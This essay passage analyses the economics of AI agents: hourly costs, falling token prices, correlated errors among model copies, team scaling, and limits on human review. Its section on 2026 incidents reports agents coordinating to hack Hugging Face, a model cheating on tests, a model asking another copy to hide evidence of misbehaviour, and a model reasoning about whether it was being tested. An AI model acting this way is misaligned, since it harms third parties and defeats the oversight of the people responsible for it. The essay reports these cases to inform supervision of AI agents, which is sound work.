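A person charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI agents may cost much more per hour of equivalent human work when the job is longer. He worried that METR's chart of the increasingly long tasks agents can complete showed what they could do at almost any price, and that few companies could afford that performance.

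Ord used another of METR's charts, which shows how long a task each model can manage as spending on tokens rises. At first, a little more spending allows much longer tasks, but the curve then flattens until even a large increase adds almost nothing. For each model, Ord found the "sweet spot" where its cost per hour of human work is lowest. That cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour.

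The same models cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's rose to $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At that rate, a two-hour attempt would cost $240. If half the attempts fail, each success would cost an average of $480, twice what a person would charge.

The models that managed longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but he notes that the chart covers only a few models. He adds that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older one, which may have made them look several times more expensive than they were.

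One plausible reason for costs to rise with length is that agents reread their earlier work. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads all its previous steps. In 100 steps it writes 100,000 tokens and rereads about 5 million, and in 200 steps it writes 200,000 and rereads about 20 million. If output costs $15 per million tokens and cached input 30 cents, the first job costs $3 and the second $9, so doubling the number of steps triples the cost. Agents can avoid some of this rereading by condensing their earlier work into notes.

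Failures can raise the cost of long jobs even more. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a simple calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on Ord's suggestion that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves every H hours, where H is its half-life. An L-hour task takes 2^(L/H) attempts on average, so if each hour of work costs c for the agent and w for a person, the agent is cheaper only when

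L < H × log₂(w/c)

If the agent costs a tenth as much per hour as a person, it is cheaper for tasks of up to 3.3 half-lives. Cutting its hourly cost by another factor of ten doubles this maximum task length to 6.6 half-lives. Doubling the agent's half-life, H, also doubles the maximum length, so for long tasks reliability matters more than price.

The model is probably too pessimistic about long tasks, because the success rate in OpenAI's own research falls more slowly than the model predicts. Companies can also split a job into parts and check each one. Suppose an agent with a half-life of one hour has an eight-hour job. If it must complete the whole job in one attempt, it needs 256 attempts on average, or about 2,000 hours of work if every attempt runs to the end. If someone checks each hour's work before the next begins, the agent needs an average of two attempts at each part, or 16 hours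 of work and 16 checks in total.

### How quickly the same work gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies mainly to another of Ord's essays, about the computing power that reinforcement learning needs. It accepts that the hardest new tasks can be expensive, but points out that they don't stay expensive. Ord's analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how much cheaper later models would make the same task.

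In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

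*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with old price lists from the Internet Archive. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. But the price of running the leading models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and generated more text. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the models' progress coincided with higher spending.

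This fall in price is for the models that gave the best performance for their cost. Across all the models in the data, including those that an older model beat on both score and price, the fall was about half as large. It also varied widely by score, from 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of AI work of a fixed quality about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. If that continued while the world's inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the amount of such work AI could do would grow about tenfold a year. That would keep up with recent growth in demand for tokens, as long as customers were content with the same quality.

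Ord's worry and Epoch AI's reply are therefore compatible. When an agent first manages a task, it may cost more than a person, and then the cost falls. If it starts at m times the human price and falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches the human price after

ln m / ln g

years. At $350 an hour, o3 cost about 2.9 times as much as METR's engineers. With a fivefold yearly fall, the same work would cost as much as theirs after about eight months. A task that started at 100 times the human price would take nearly three years. Forecasts based only on what agents can do will therefore be too early for tasks that start out very expensive, but usually by months or a few years.

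A broader measure of prices shows a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices, and ratings of the models' abilities based on 4,605 benchmark scores, to estimate that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to reach a given score. Prices of existing models barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from new models that could do more than the ones they replaced and cost about the same.

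Even the 40% is uncertain, as Zhu's estimates ranged from 29% to 59% a year depending on how he handled errors in the ability ratings and which benchmarks he used. Two months accounted for half of the fall, and he found none in the first seven months of 2026. This doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because his margin of error for those seven months allows for either a fall or a rise.

The price of a finished task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price of each token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. But a customer who used to ask for a 500-token answer may now run an agent that processes several million tokens, and her bill will rise even though each token costs a sixtieth as much.

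Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks directly, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it rose or fell. He had only one count of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. He withdrew an estimate for completed tasks from an earlier published version. He notes that Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given performance fell about thirteenfold a year, but he could neither confirm nor refute this because his data include only 14 of the 87 models behind the lowest costs in that study.

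The evidence suggests that the lowest cost of doing a fixed task is falling rapidly, at least on benchmarks. A typical company's cost per finished task may not be falling as fast, because it also depends on checking, failures and how often the company switches to a cheaper model.

### Token budgets

An agent's bill depends on how many steps and attempts a job takes, so a company can't know it in advance as it does an employee's salary. Employees also find new uses for agents as the agents improve, so a company can spend more in total even when the same work is getting cheaper.

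Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports cited by Epoch AI, which converts this to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.7, and including the text that agents reread as they work, that would cost around $60 per employee per day, or about $150 million a month for the whole company. Meta may well have paid less by using cheaper models or its own.

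Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over 230 working days, an engineer who always reached that limit would use $69,000 of tokens, about a third of the $200,000 salary in the earlier example. She would need to do at least a third more work to justify the expense. If she doesn't, the company can lower the limit, which is much easier than cutting its spending on staff by the same amount.

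## Whether many copies make a productive team

A company that pays for a thousand copies of a model can get a thousand times as much done if it gives each copy a separate task, such as a different contract to check. But if it gives them all the same hard question, they may all return the same wrong answer.

Imas and colleagues set out the optimistic case. People lose information whenever they explain their work to each other, and they have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model represent information in the same way, can share whole files instead of summaries, and can all have the same goal. If a central model could also absorb what each copy learns, as Dwarkesh Patel proposes, a large team of AI agents would avoid much of the control loss that limits human firms. Only some of this has been built so far.

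### What copies can share today

Besides sharing weights, copies can start from the same point in a job, because an operator can give many of them the stored record of what one agent has read. For example, after one agent reads a large program, the operator can use its record to start fifty agents that have all read it.

Copies of an AI agent are harder to merge than to create. After an hour of separate work, fifty copies have fifty different records, and commercial systems have no standard way to merge these, so the copies have to send each other text. If each has produced 100,000 tokens, reading everything means processing 5 million tokens, several times what most leading models can take in at once. Each copy therefore usually writes a summary that leaves out details, much as a human manager does. Researchers have experimented with passing one model's internal representations directly to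 another, but agents in practical use still mostly exchange messages and files.

Copies pool what they learn mainly during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs many copies on practice tasks, scores their attempts and uses all the scores to update one set of weights, so every later copy benefits. But the weights normally stay fixed while a copy works for a customer. If one copy finds that a client's accounting system rejects dates in American format, the others can use that information only if it leaves a note where they will read it. Patel's merging, which could turn such findings into changes to the weights, is still a proposal. A known difficulty is that training a model on new material can make it worse at things it could already do.

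Copies with the same weights and the same goal may still fail to help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model, each of which needed pieces from the others to finish its tasks. The copies lost nothing by sending a piece, and their instructions were to cooperate and earn as much as possible for the group. Across eight models from 2025, the teams completed between 6% and 79% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed.

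OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%. When the researchers had a program answer every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its copies could do the tasks but often didn't share information. A small payment for sharing helped models that had this problem, while models that were bad at the task itself gained more from explicit step-by-step instructions. Newer models may behave differently, but a company can't assume that copies of the same model will cooperate.

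### Why copies make the same mistakes

A second doctor is worth consulting because she may notice something the first missed. A second copy of an AI model has had the same training as the first, so it will tend to go wrong on the same questions, although its answers can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random.

Statisticians have a standard way to measure what this costs. If N people or agents answer a question, and the correlation between any two of their answers is ρ, together they provide as much information as

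N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty agents with no correlation count as thirty. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.9.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked how this number changes as a team grows. (Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer, reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone.) They assumed that the correlation in a team of N agents is cN^(−β), where c sets how high it is and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. The effective team size is then

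N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The result depends mostly on β. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same however many agents join, and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With β at 0.25, a large team needs about sixteen times as many agents to double its effective size. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents. The table shows effective team sizes when c is 0.57.

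| Agents | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 300 | 1.75 | 7.2 | 191 |

One experiment gave results close to the β = 0 column. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave difficult arithmetic problems to teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading everyone else's. They estimated c at 0.57 and β at almost exactly 0. For thirty agents, the formula then gives 30 / (1 + 0.57 × 29), or about 1.7. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the limit was lower, at about 1.2.

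Some of the correlation between the copies' answers existed before they debated. On one of the multiple-choice sets, their first answers had a correlation of 0.97. On the arithmetic problems, the correlation rose from 0.51 before the debate to 0.78 after it, because copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer.

The researchers' theory of this switching predicts that only the total number of answers an agent reads should matter. If each majority answer has a 5% chance of changing a dissenting agent's answer, there is a 54% chance that the agent still disagrees after reading 12 of them (0.95^12). The chance falls to 5% after 58, the number a member of a team of thirty reads in two rounds. In the experiments, reading four other agents' answers in each of three rounds produced about as much agreement as reading two in each of six.

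When the copies reconsidered their own arithmetic without seeing anyone else's, thirty of them counted as about six. This is higher than 1.7 but doesn't necessarily mean the teams did better, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong and the different answers may all be mistakes. When the researchers counted only whether each copy was right or wrong, these teams also reached a fixed limit.

Mixing models raised the limit but didn't remove it. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a c of 0.35 on the arithmetic problems, which raised the limit from about 1.8 to 2.9. On the multiple-choice questions, it rose from about 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9. More varied mistakes don't guarantee better answers, though. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, paired a Llama model with a Qwen model and found that their errors were less correlated than those of a single model's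 copies, but the accuracy of their votes rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to the best models. Most of the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion weights and the largest open one had 32 billion, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. Copies of the stronger models were more correlated. On the arithmetic problems, c rose to 0.77 for the 32-billion-weight model and 0.95 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is partly because the stronger models were more accurate, and copies that all get the right answer also agree. If a model answers every question correctly, its effective team size is 1, but a second copy couldn't improve its answers anyway.

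The formula also applies only to several agents answering the same question. It says nothing against giving thirty copies thirty different questions.

### Discussion compared with more attempts

Many studies have reported that a team of agents who discuss a problem beats a single agent, but the discussion uses many more tokens. A debate among five agents over three rounds needs at least fifteen model calls, and the later ones are long because each agent has to read the others' answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, one such debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts by a single agent. To be fair, a team should be compared with a majority vote among separate attempts that use the same number of tokens in total.

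In the clearest case from a reanalysis of nine published studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the same five agents' first answers, taken before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore used extra tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with the vote.

In 123 comparisons across the studies, a team beat a single attempt and was also compared with a vote among several attempts. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote. On average, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower than voting or another method with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical reviews of multi-agent systems, so this average probably exaggerates how badly teams do in general.

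In his own test, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated hard multiple-choice questions and got 56.7% right. A vote among sixteen separate attempts used fewer tokens and got 58.1% right, a difference small enough to be chance. But all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. This matters to a company that treats agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use.

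Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether the content of the discussion mattered by replacing the other agents' answers with answers to different questions. On the arithmetic problems, this produced about as much diversity as having each copy reconsider its own answer. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% with either debate or self-correction. The copies seem to have benefited from reconsidering their answers, which a single agent can also do.

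Discussion can still help if agents know different things, if something outside the model can check their answers, or if different models make different mistakes. But different information alone isn't enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed puzzles with four possible answers in which each of five copies saw only some of the evidence, and the evidence they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. After debating, the five copies were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In just 6% of the puzzles, every copy mentioned all the evidence it had beyond what all five shared.

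### Splitting work and putting it back together

Most companies would divide a large job among a thousand agents rather than have them all vote on one question, so the results depend on how well the agents can combine their parts.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models on thirty tasks. Each task divided data among 2 to 100 copies of a model and required an answer that depended on all of it. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each copy can process its own data and report one result. In the hardest, such as sorting a whole list, any copy may need data from any other.

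The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 62% of the time on the easiest group of tasks and 12% on the hardest. Success on the easiest tasks stayed above 40% even with 100 agents, but on the hardest it fell to zero once there were 50. With another model, a team of just two agents performed 15% to 49% worse than one agent that had all the data.

The agents were better at passing on information than at using it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's answers earned 88% on a scale that gave credit for partly correct work, but its success rate was 62%. The test was strict because every agent had to end up with the complete answer, while a company usually needs only one good copy of a report. An ordinary program could do all thirty tasks almost instantly, but many jobs that no ordinary program can do, such as reconciling the claims in a hundred legal documents, also require combining information from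 every part.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents with a central coordinator, agents talking directly to each other, and agents with both a coordinator and direct communication. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same tools and a similar computing budget. A coordinated team did about 80% better than one agent at analysing companies' finances, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On planning tasks in which each step changes what is possible next, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%, as Imas and colleagues report.

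Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks by itself. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes for other agents to correct, but coordinating with them still uses part of its budget. If this pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though better models will also make it possible to attempt larger tasks.

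A simple calculation shows why adding agents can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a job contains W hours of work that N agents can divide equally, and each agent in the team adds h hours of coordination that the whole team has to wait for. The job then takes

W/N + hN

hours, which is shortest when N is the square root of W/h. If W is 100 and h is 1, the best team has ten agents and takes 20 hours. A team of twenty takes 25. If better tools cut h to 0.01 hours, the best team has a hundred agents and takes two hours. In a task where each step depends on the last, the agents can't even divide the W hours, so each new colleague only adds to the time.

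*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell in this way when one to eight copies of a model took turns in a discussion. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers kept the length of the text constant in this test, so longer inputs didn't cause the decline. Smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, didn't gain from additional agents.

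The exact peak isn't reliable, because each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times. The difference between four agents and eight is four correct answers out of 51. Larger drops are harder to dismiss, such as the 27 percentage points Llama 3.1 70B lost on logical reasoning between one agent and eight. Extra agents reduced accuracy less on questions about facts.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for an equivalent of Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late software project delays it further. They had between 1 and 32 agents build eight simple web applications, such as a shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. The test didn't measure whether larger teams finished sooner or wrote better software, so it doesn't show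 that eight is the best team size.

Wu and colleagues measured quality and speed in a separate comparison, where a coordinator assigned jobs to specialised agents and combined their results. This team completed 86% of the required features, compared with 82% for Anthropic's Claude Code working as a single agent. It used about the same number of tokens but took 215 seconds instead of 160. Using a team brought little benefit on these small applications, which were roughly 450 to 1,100 lines long.

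Teams also fail for reasons that have little to do with the number of agents. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of seven multi-agent systems at work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in their analysis of more than 200 records, 42% of the failures came from poor specifications, 37% from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and 21% from inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a collection of more than 1,600 records and quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models alone won't fix all of these problems.

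Imas and colleagues cite the same research to show that multi-agent systems fail on 41% to 87% of tasks, and they attribute the failures to poor coordination. But a single agent would have failed at some of those tasks too. The largest group of failures is also the easiest for a human manager to prevent, because the manager can write clearer instructions before the agents start.

### Four large projects

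Some of the most impressive work by teams of agents was done outside controlled experiments. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 at once for about two weeks. They wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can follow. It had about 100,000 lines of code, cost just under $20,000 in tokens, and could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

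Carlini didn't write any of the compiler, but he chose the goal and spent much of his time improving the tests. He could use large collections of existing tests because programmers have been testing C compilers for decades. Each agent picked its own next job and left a small text file telling the others what it was working on. While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could fix a different one.

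This stopped working when the agents reached Linux, because compiling it was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they were little better than one agent. Carlini's solution was to compile most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection. Different agents could then search different files.

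The finished compiler had serious weaknesses. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. By the end, new features often broke existing ones.

The port of Bun was in some ways an easier problem, because a finished version already existed. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its developers had written it mainly in a language called Zig. In July 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that about 50 workflows in Claude Code had rewritten it in another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner knew better than almost anyone what the result should do, and the agents could consult the original code. Bun also had a large set of tests that run JavaScript through the finished program, so the same tests work for both versions. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude Code, so it had an interest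 in the project going well.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, tried a project with weaker tests. In January 2026, it reported that hundreds of agents had worked on a new web browser for nearly a week and written more than a million lines of code. In Cursor's first attempts, all the agents had equal status and locked shared files while they worked on them. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because the others were waiting for locked files. Without anyone in charge, the agents also avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes.

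Cursor's engineers then gave the agents different roles. Planners divided up the work, workers each completed one job without talking to other workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. People contributed mainly by designing this organisation and its instructions. The agents had published web standards to follow and a compiler to find some errors, but outside developers had trouble compiling the published code. Once it worked, the browser could show simple pages with visible faults, and it used some existing components. Cursor later explained that requiring every change to be free of errors had slowed the group down, so it had let agents leave small faults for others to fix. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did.

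The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to organise its own team, as Bhabra describes in *The swarm that designs itself*. One copy, the orchestrator, decides how to divide a task, writes instructions for each worker, and combines their results, so no person has to design the team. Training updated the orchestrator's weights but not the workers'. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions with short answers that a computer can check, the team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. It also finished up to 4.5 times as fast.

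Moonshot said the system could use up to 100 workers. If it used all 100 in the fastest case, Amdahl's law implies that about a fifth of the work still had to happen one step at a time. Outside benchmarks, a user may have no automatic way to check whether the combined answer is right.

Bhabra, who works for a company that sells AI inference, built his own version and had it check 512 files of code for security problems. It used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. He estimated that a single agent running Claude Opus would need around 300 million tokens and cost $300, mostly because it would keep rereading earlier files. But he projected those figures from a run that he stopped after about 7% of the code. The two systems also used different models, and he didn't report which found more real faults. Much of the saving came from giving each worker a short text to read. A single agent that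 started afresh every few files could save most of the same tokens, but would take longer.

None of these four projects repeated the same job with half as many agents, so we can't tell exactly what doubling the number achieved. The projects do show that a team can finish work far too large for one agent in a single session. The two with the most convincing results, the compiler and Bun, also had the best tests.

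### When twice as many copies do nearly twice as much

Doubling the number of copies should nearly double the output when a job consists of many separate pieces, as long as there are enough pieces to keep every copy busy. Examples include translating ten thousand product descriptions and checking ten thousand contracts for the same list of clauses. The copies don't need to communicate, and it doesn't matter much that they make the same kinds of mistakes, because a mistake in one piece doesn't cause mistakes in the others. They still have to be rare enough for the work to be useful, since a misunderstanding that occurs in one contract will probably recur in hundreds.

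Extra copies also help when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, as with a formal mathematical proof that a computer can check, or a fault in a program. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 9.6% with ten copies and 18.2% with twenty. With 200 copies the chance is 87%, so doubling to 400 adds only about 12 percentage points. If the model consistently makes a mistake that prevents it from solving the problem, all 400 copies will fail.

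Large software projects fall in between. Doubling the number of agents helps a lot while there are many unrelated features to add or faults to fix, but much less when the remaining problems have a common cause or every agent has to change the same files. Finding a new way to divide the work can sometimes restore the benefit, as Carlini did with GCC, but that takes skill, and current agents don't seem to be very good at it. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the leading AI companies to coordination between agents, and most to single agents that could work on a problem for longer.

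Adding a second thousand copies to the first thousand helps least when the task is one long chain of reasoning or one difficult judgment, such as how to design a new chip or whether to buy a competitor. The extra copies can collect more facts in parallel, but one agent or person still has to fit them together, and a vote among copies is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. For this kind of work, a company will usually gain more from using a better model or letting one copy think for longer.

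## Whether AI agents follow instructions, and who checks their work

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model has to make sure the copies do what the company wants. Human employees may prefer an easier week, a larger department or a job at a competitor, so firms spend heavily on supervision and incentives. An AI agent has no salary or career, and Dwarkesh Patel therefore claims in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a firm made up of copies of one AI would have no principal-agent problem.

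### What an agent is trying to do

Patel is right that some familiar problems with human workers disappear with AI agents. A copy of a model can't resign and take what it knows to a rival, as an engineer can. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. Testing also costs less per worker. An employer has to interview engineers one at a time, but a developer can spend $1 million testing one model and then run 10,000 copies of it, at a testing cost of $100 each.

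Hadfield and Koh don't think this settles the matter. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for reaching a goal, and no developer can write down everything a good worker should and shouldn't do while pursuing it. Economists see the same problem in contracts, which are always incomplete. But a builder knows he shouldn't block the neighbours' drive even if his contract doesn't mention it, and a court can settle most of the remaining questions.

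An AI agent may fill gaps in its instructions differently than a person would. For example, a customer-service agent trained to serve as many customers as possible may learn to end conversations quickly, even when the customer still needs help. A bonus or a stricter supervisor wouldn't fix this, because the agent isn't holding back effort. The developer has to notice the problem and change the training.

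Even if the developer chooses the goal well, the model may learn to pursue a different one, and nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights. As Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The model had not done this before that training.

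### The incidents of 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together for days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, although none had a career or salary to gain from the hack. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, copies often failed to share information despite instructions to cooperate. A company therefore can't rely on copies to cooperate on their task, and they may cooperate on something else.

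A month before the attack, METR (2026) couldn't give a firm figure for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the higher figure is far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. An agent that cheats on tests may also give its employer work that passes every check but doesn't do the job.

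METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

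These cases come mostly from testing, so they don't show how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary office work. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent with no career to advance simply does what its employer wants.

### One defect in every copy

A firm that catches one dishonest engineer can dismiss her and keep the others, but if it catches one copy of a model misbehaving, the other copies may do the same thing in the same situation because they have the same weights.

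Suppose each worker a company might hire has a 1% chance of some dangerous habit, such as deleting records that look like duplicates. Of 1,000 people, about ten will have the habit, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of the habit, either all of them have it or none do. The average is ten in both cases, but only with the copies is there a serious risk that all 1,000 workers will delete records. The ten or so people with the habit would also have about 990 colleagues without it who might notice what they were doing.

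The same defect can affect many companies if they use the same model. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which automated trading programs probably made worse. The crash wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares in 15 minutes.

A defect shared by every copy of an AI agent is easier to find, because testing one copy tests them all. If a fault appears in one task in a thousand, a developer who runs 3,000 varied tests has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3,000). To find an equally rare habit among 1,000 people, an employer would have to run 3,000 tests on each of them.

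Tests can easily miss very rare faults. A fault that appears in one task in a million has only a 0.3% chance of turning up in 3,000 tests, but a company whose agents do a million tasks a day will see it about once a day. Tests also become less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

Corrections spread among AI agents as easily as defects do. If a developer corrects a model's weights, every later copy includes the correction, and a company can change the standing instructions of all its agents in minutes. Teaching 1,000 people a new procedure takes much longer, and some will forget it.

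But the correction has to remove the cause. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably work. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the developer must either withdraw every copy or keep running a model with a known fault. A hurried fix could also introduce a new defect in every copy, since the insecure-code experiment showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Software companies reduce this risk by giving a new version to a small share of users first, and operators of AI agents can do the same.

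### How much work people can check

As long as a company can't fully trust its agents, someone has to check what they produce. If M people can each check k pieces of work a day, and N agents each produce a pieces, the number of checked pieces per day is the smaller of

aN and kM

If ten reviewers can each check ten pieces of work and each agent produces two, the reviewers can keep up with at most 50 agents, and adding another would leave two pieces unchecked.

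*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company as it ran into this limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

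By the end of that period, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of the increase might have happened without AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI had increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave an average gain of only 14% to 18%, but the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use AI more.

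The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. But there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before (3.1 × 21/39). The number of reviewers had grown by almost as much, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. So k, at least for careful reviews, hardly changed. The number of pull requests without a reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled. The company relied on AI to make up for this, and the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

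Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so quality didn't visibly collapse. This could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, in which case the limit is less strict than the formula suggests. It could also mean that the damage takes longer to appear, because the number of reversals is a poor measure of security holes or of code that has become harder to maintain. The company placed no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. He and his colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

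### More code than finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing a program and people using it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished versions they released by 30%.

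Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is a little unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how fully autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people can't easily replace AI output with their own effort, or the reverse. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at very high values either can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version with one step and equal weights, output is

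Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

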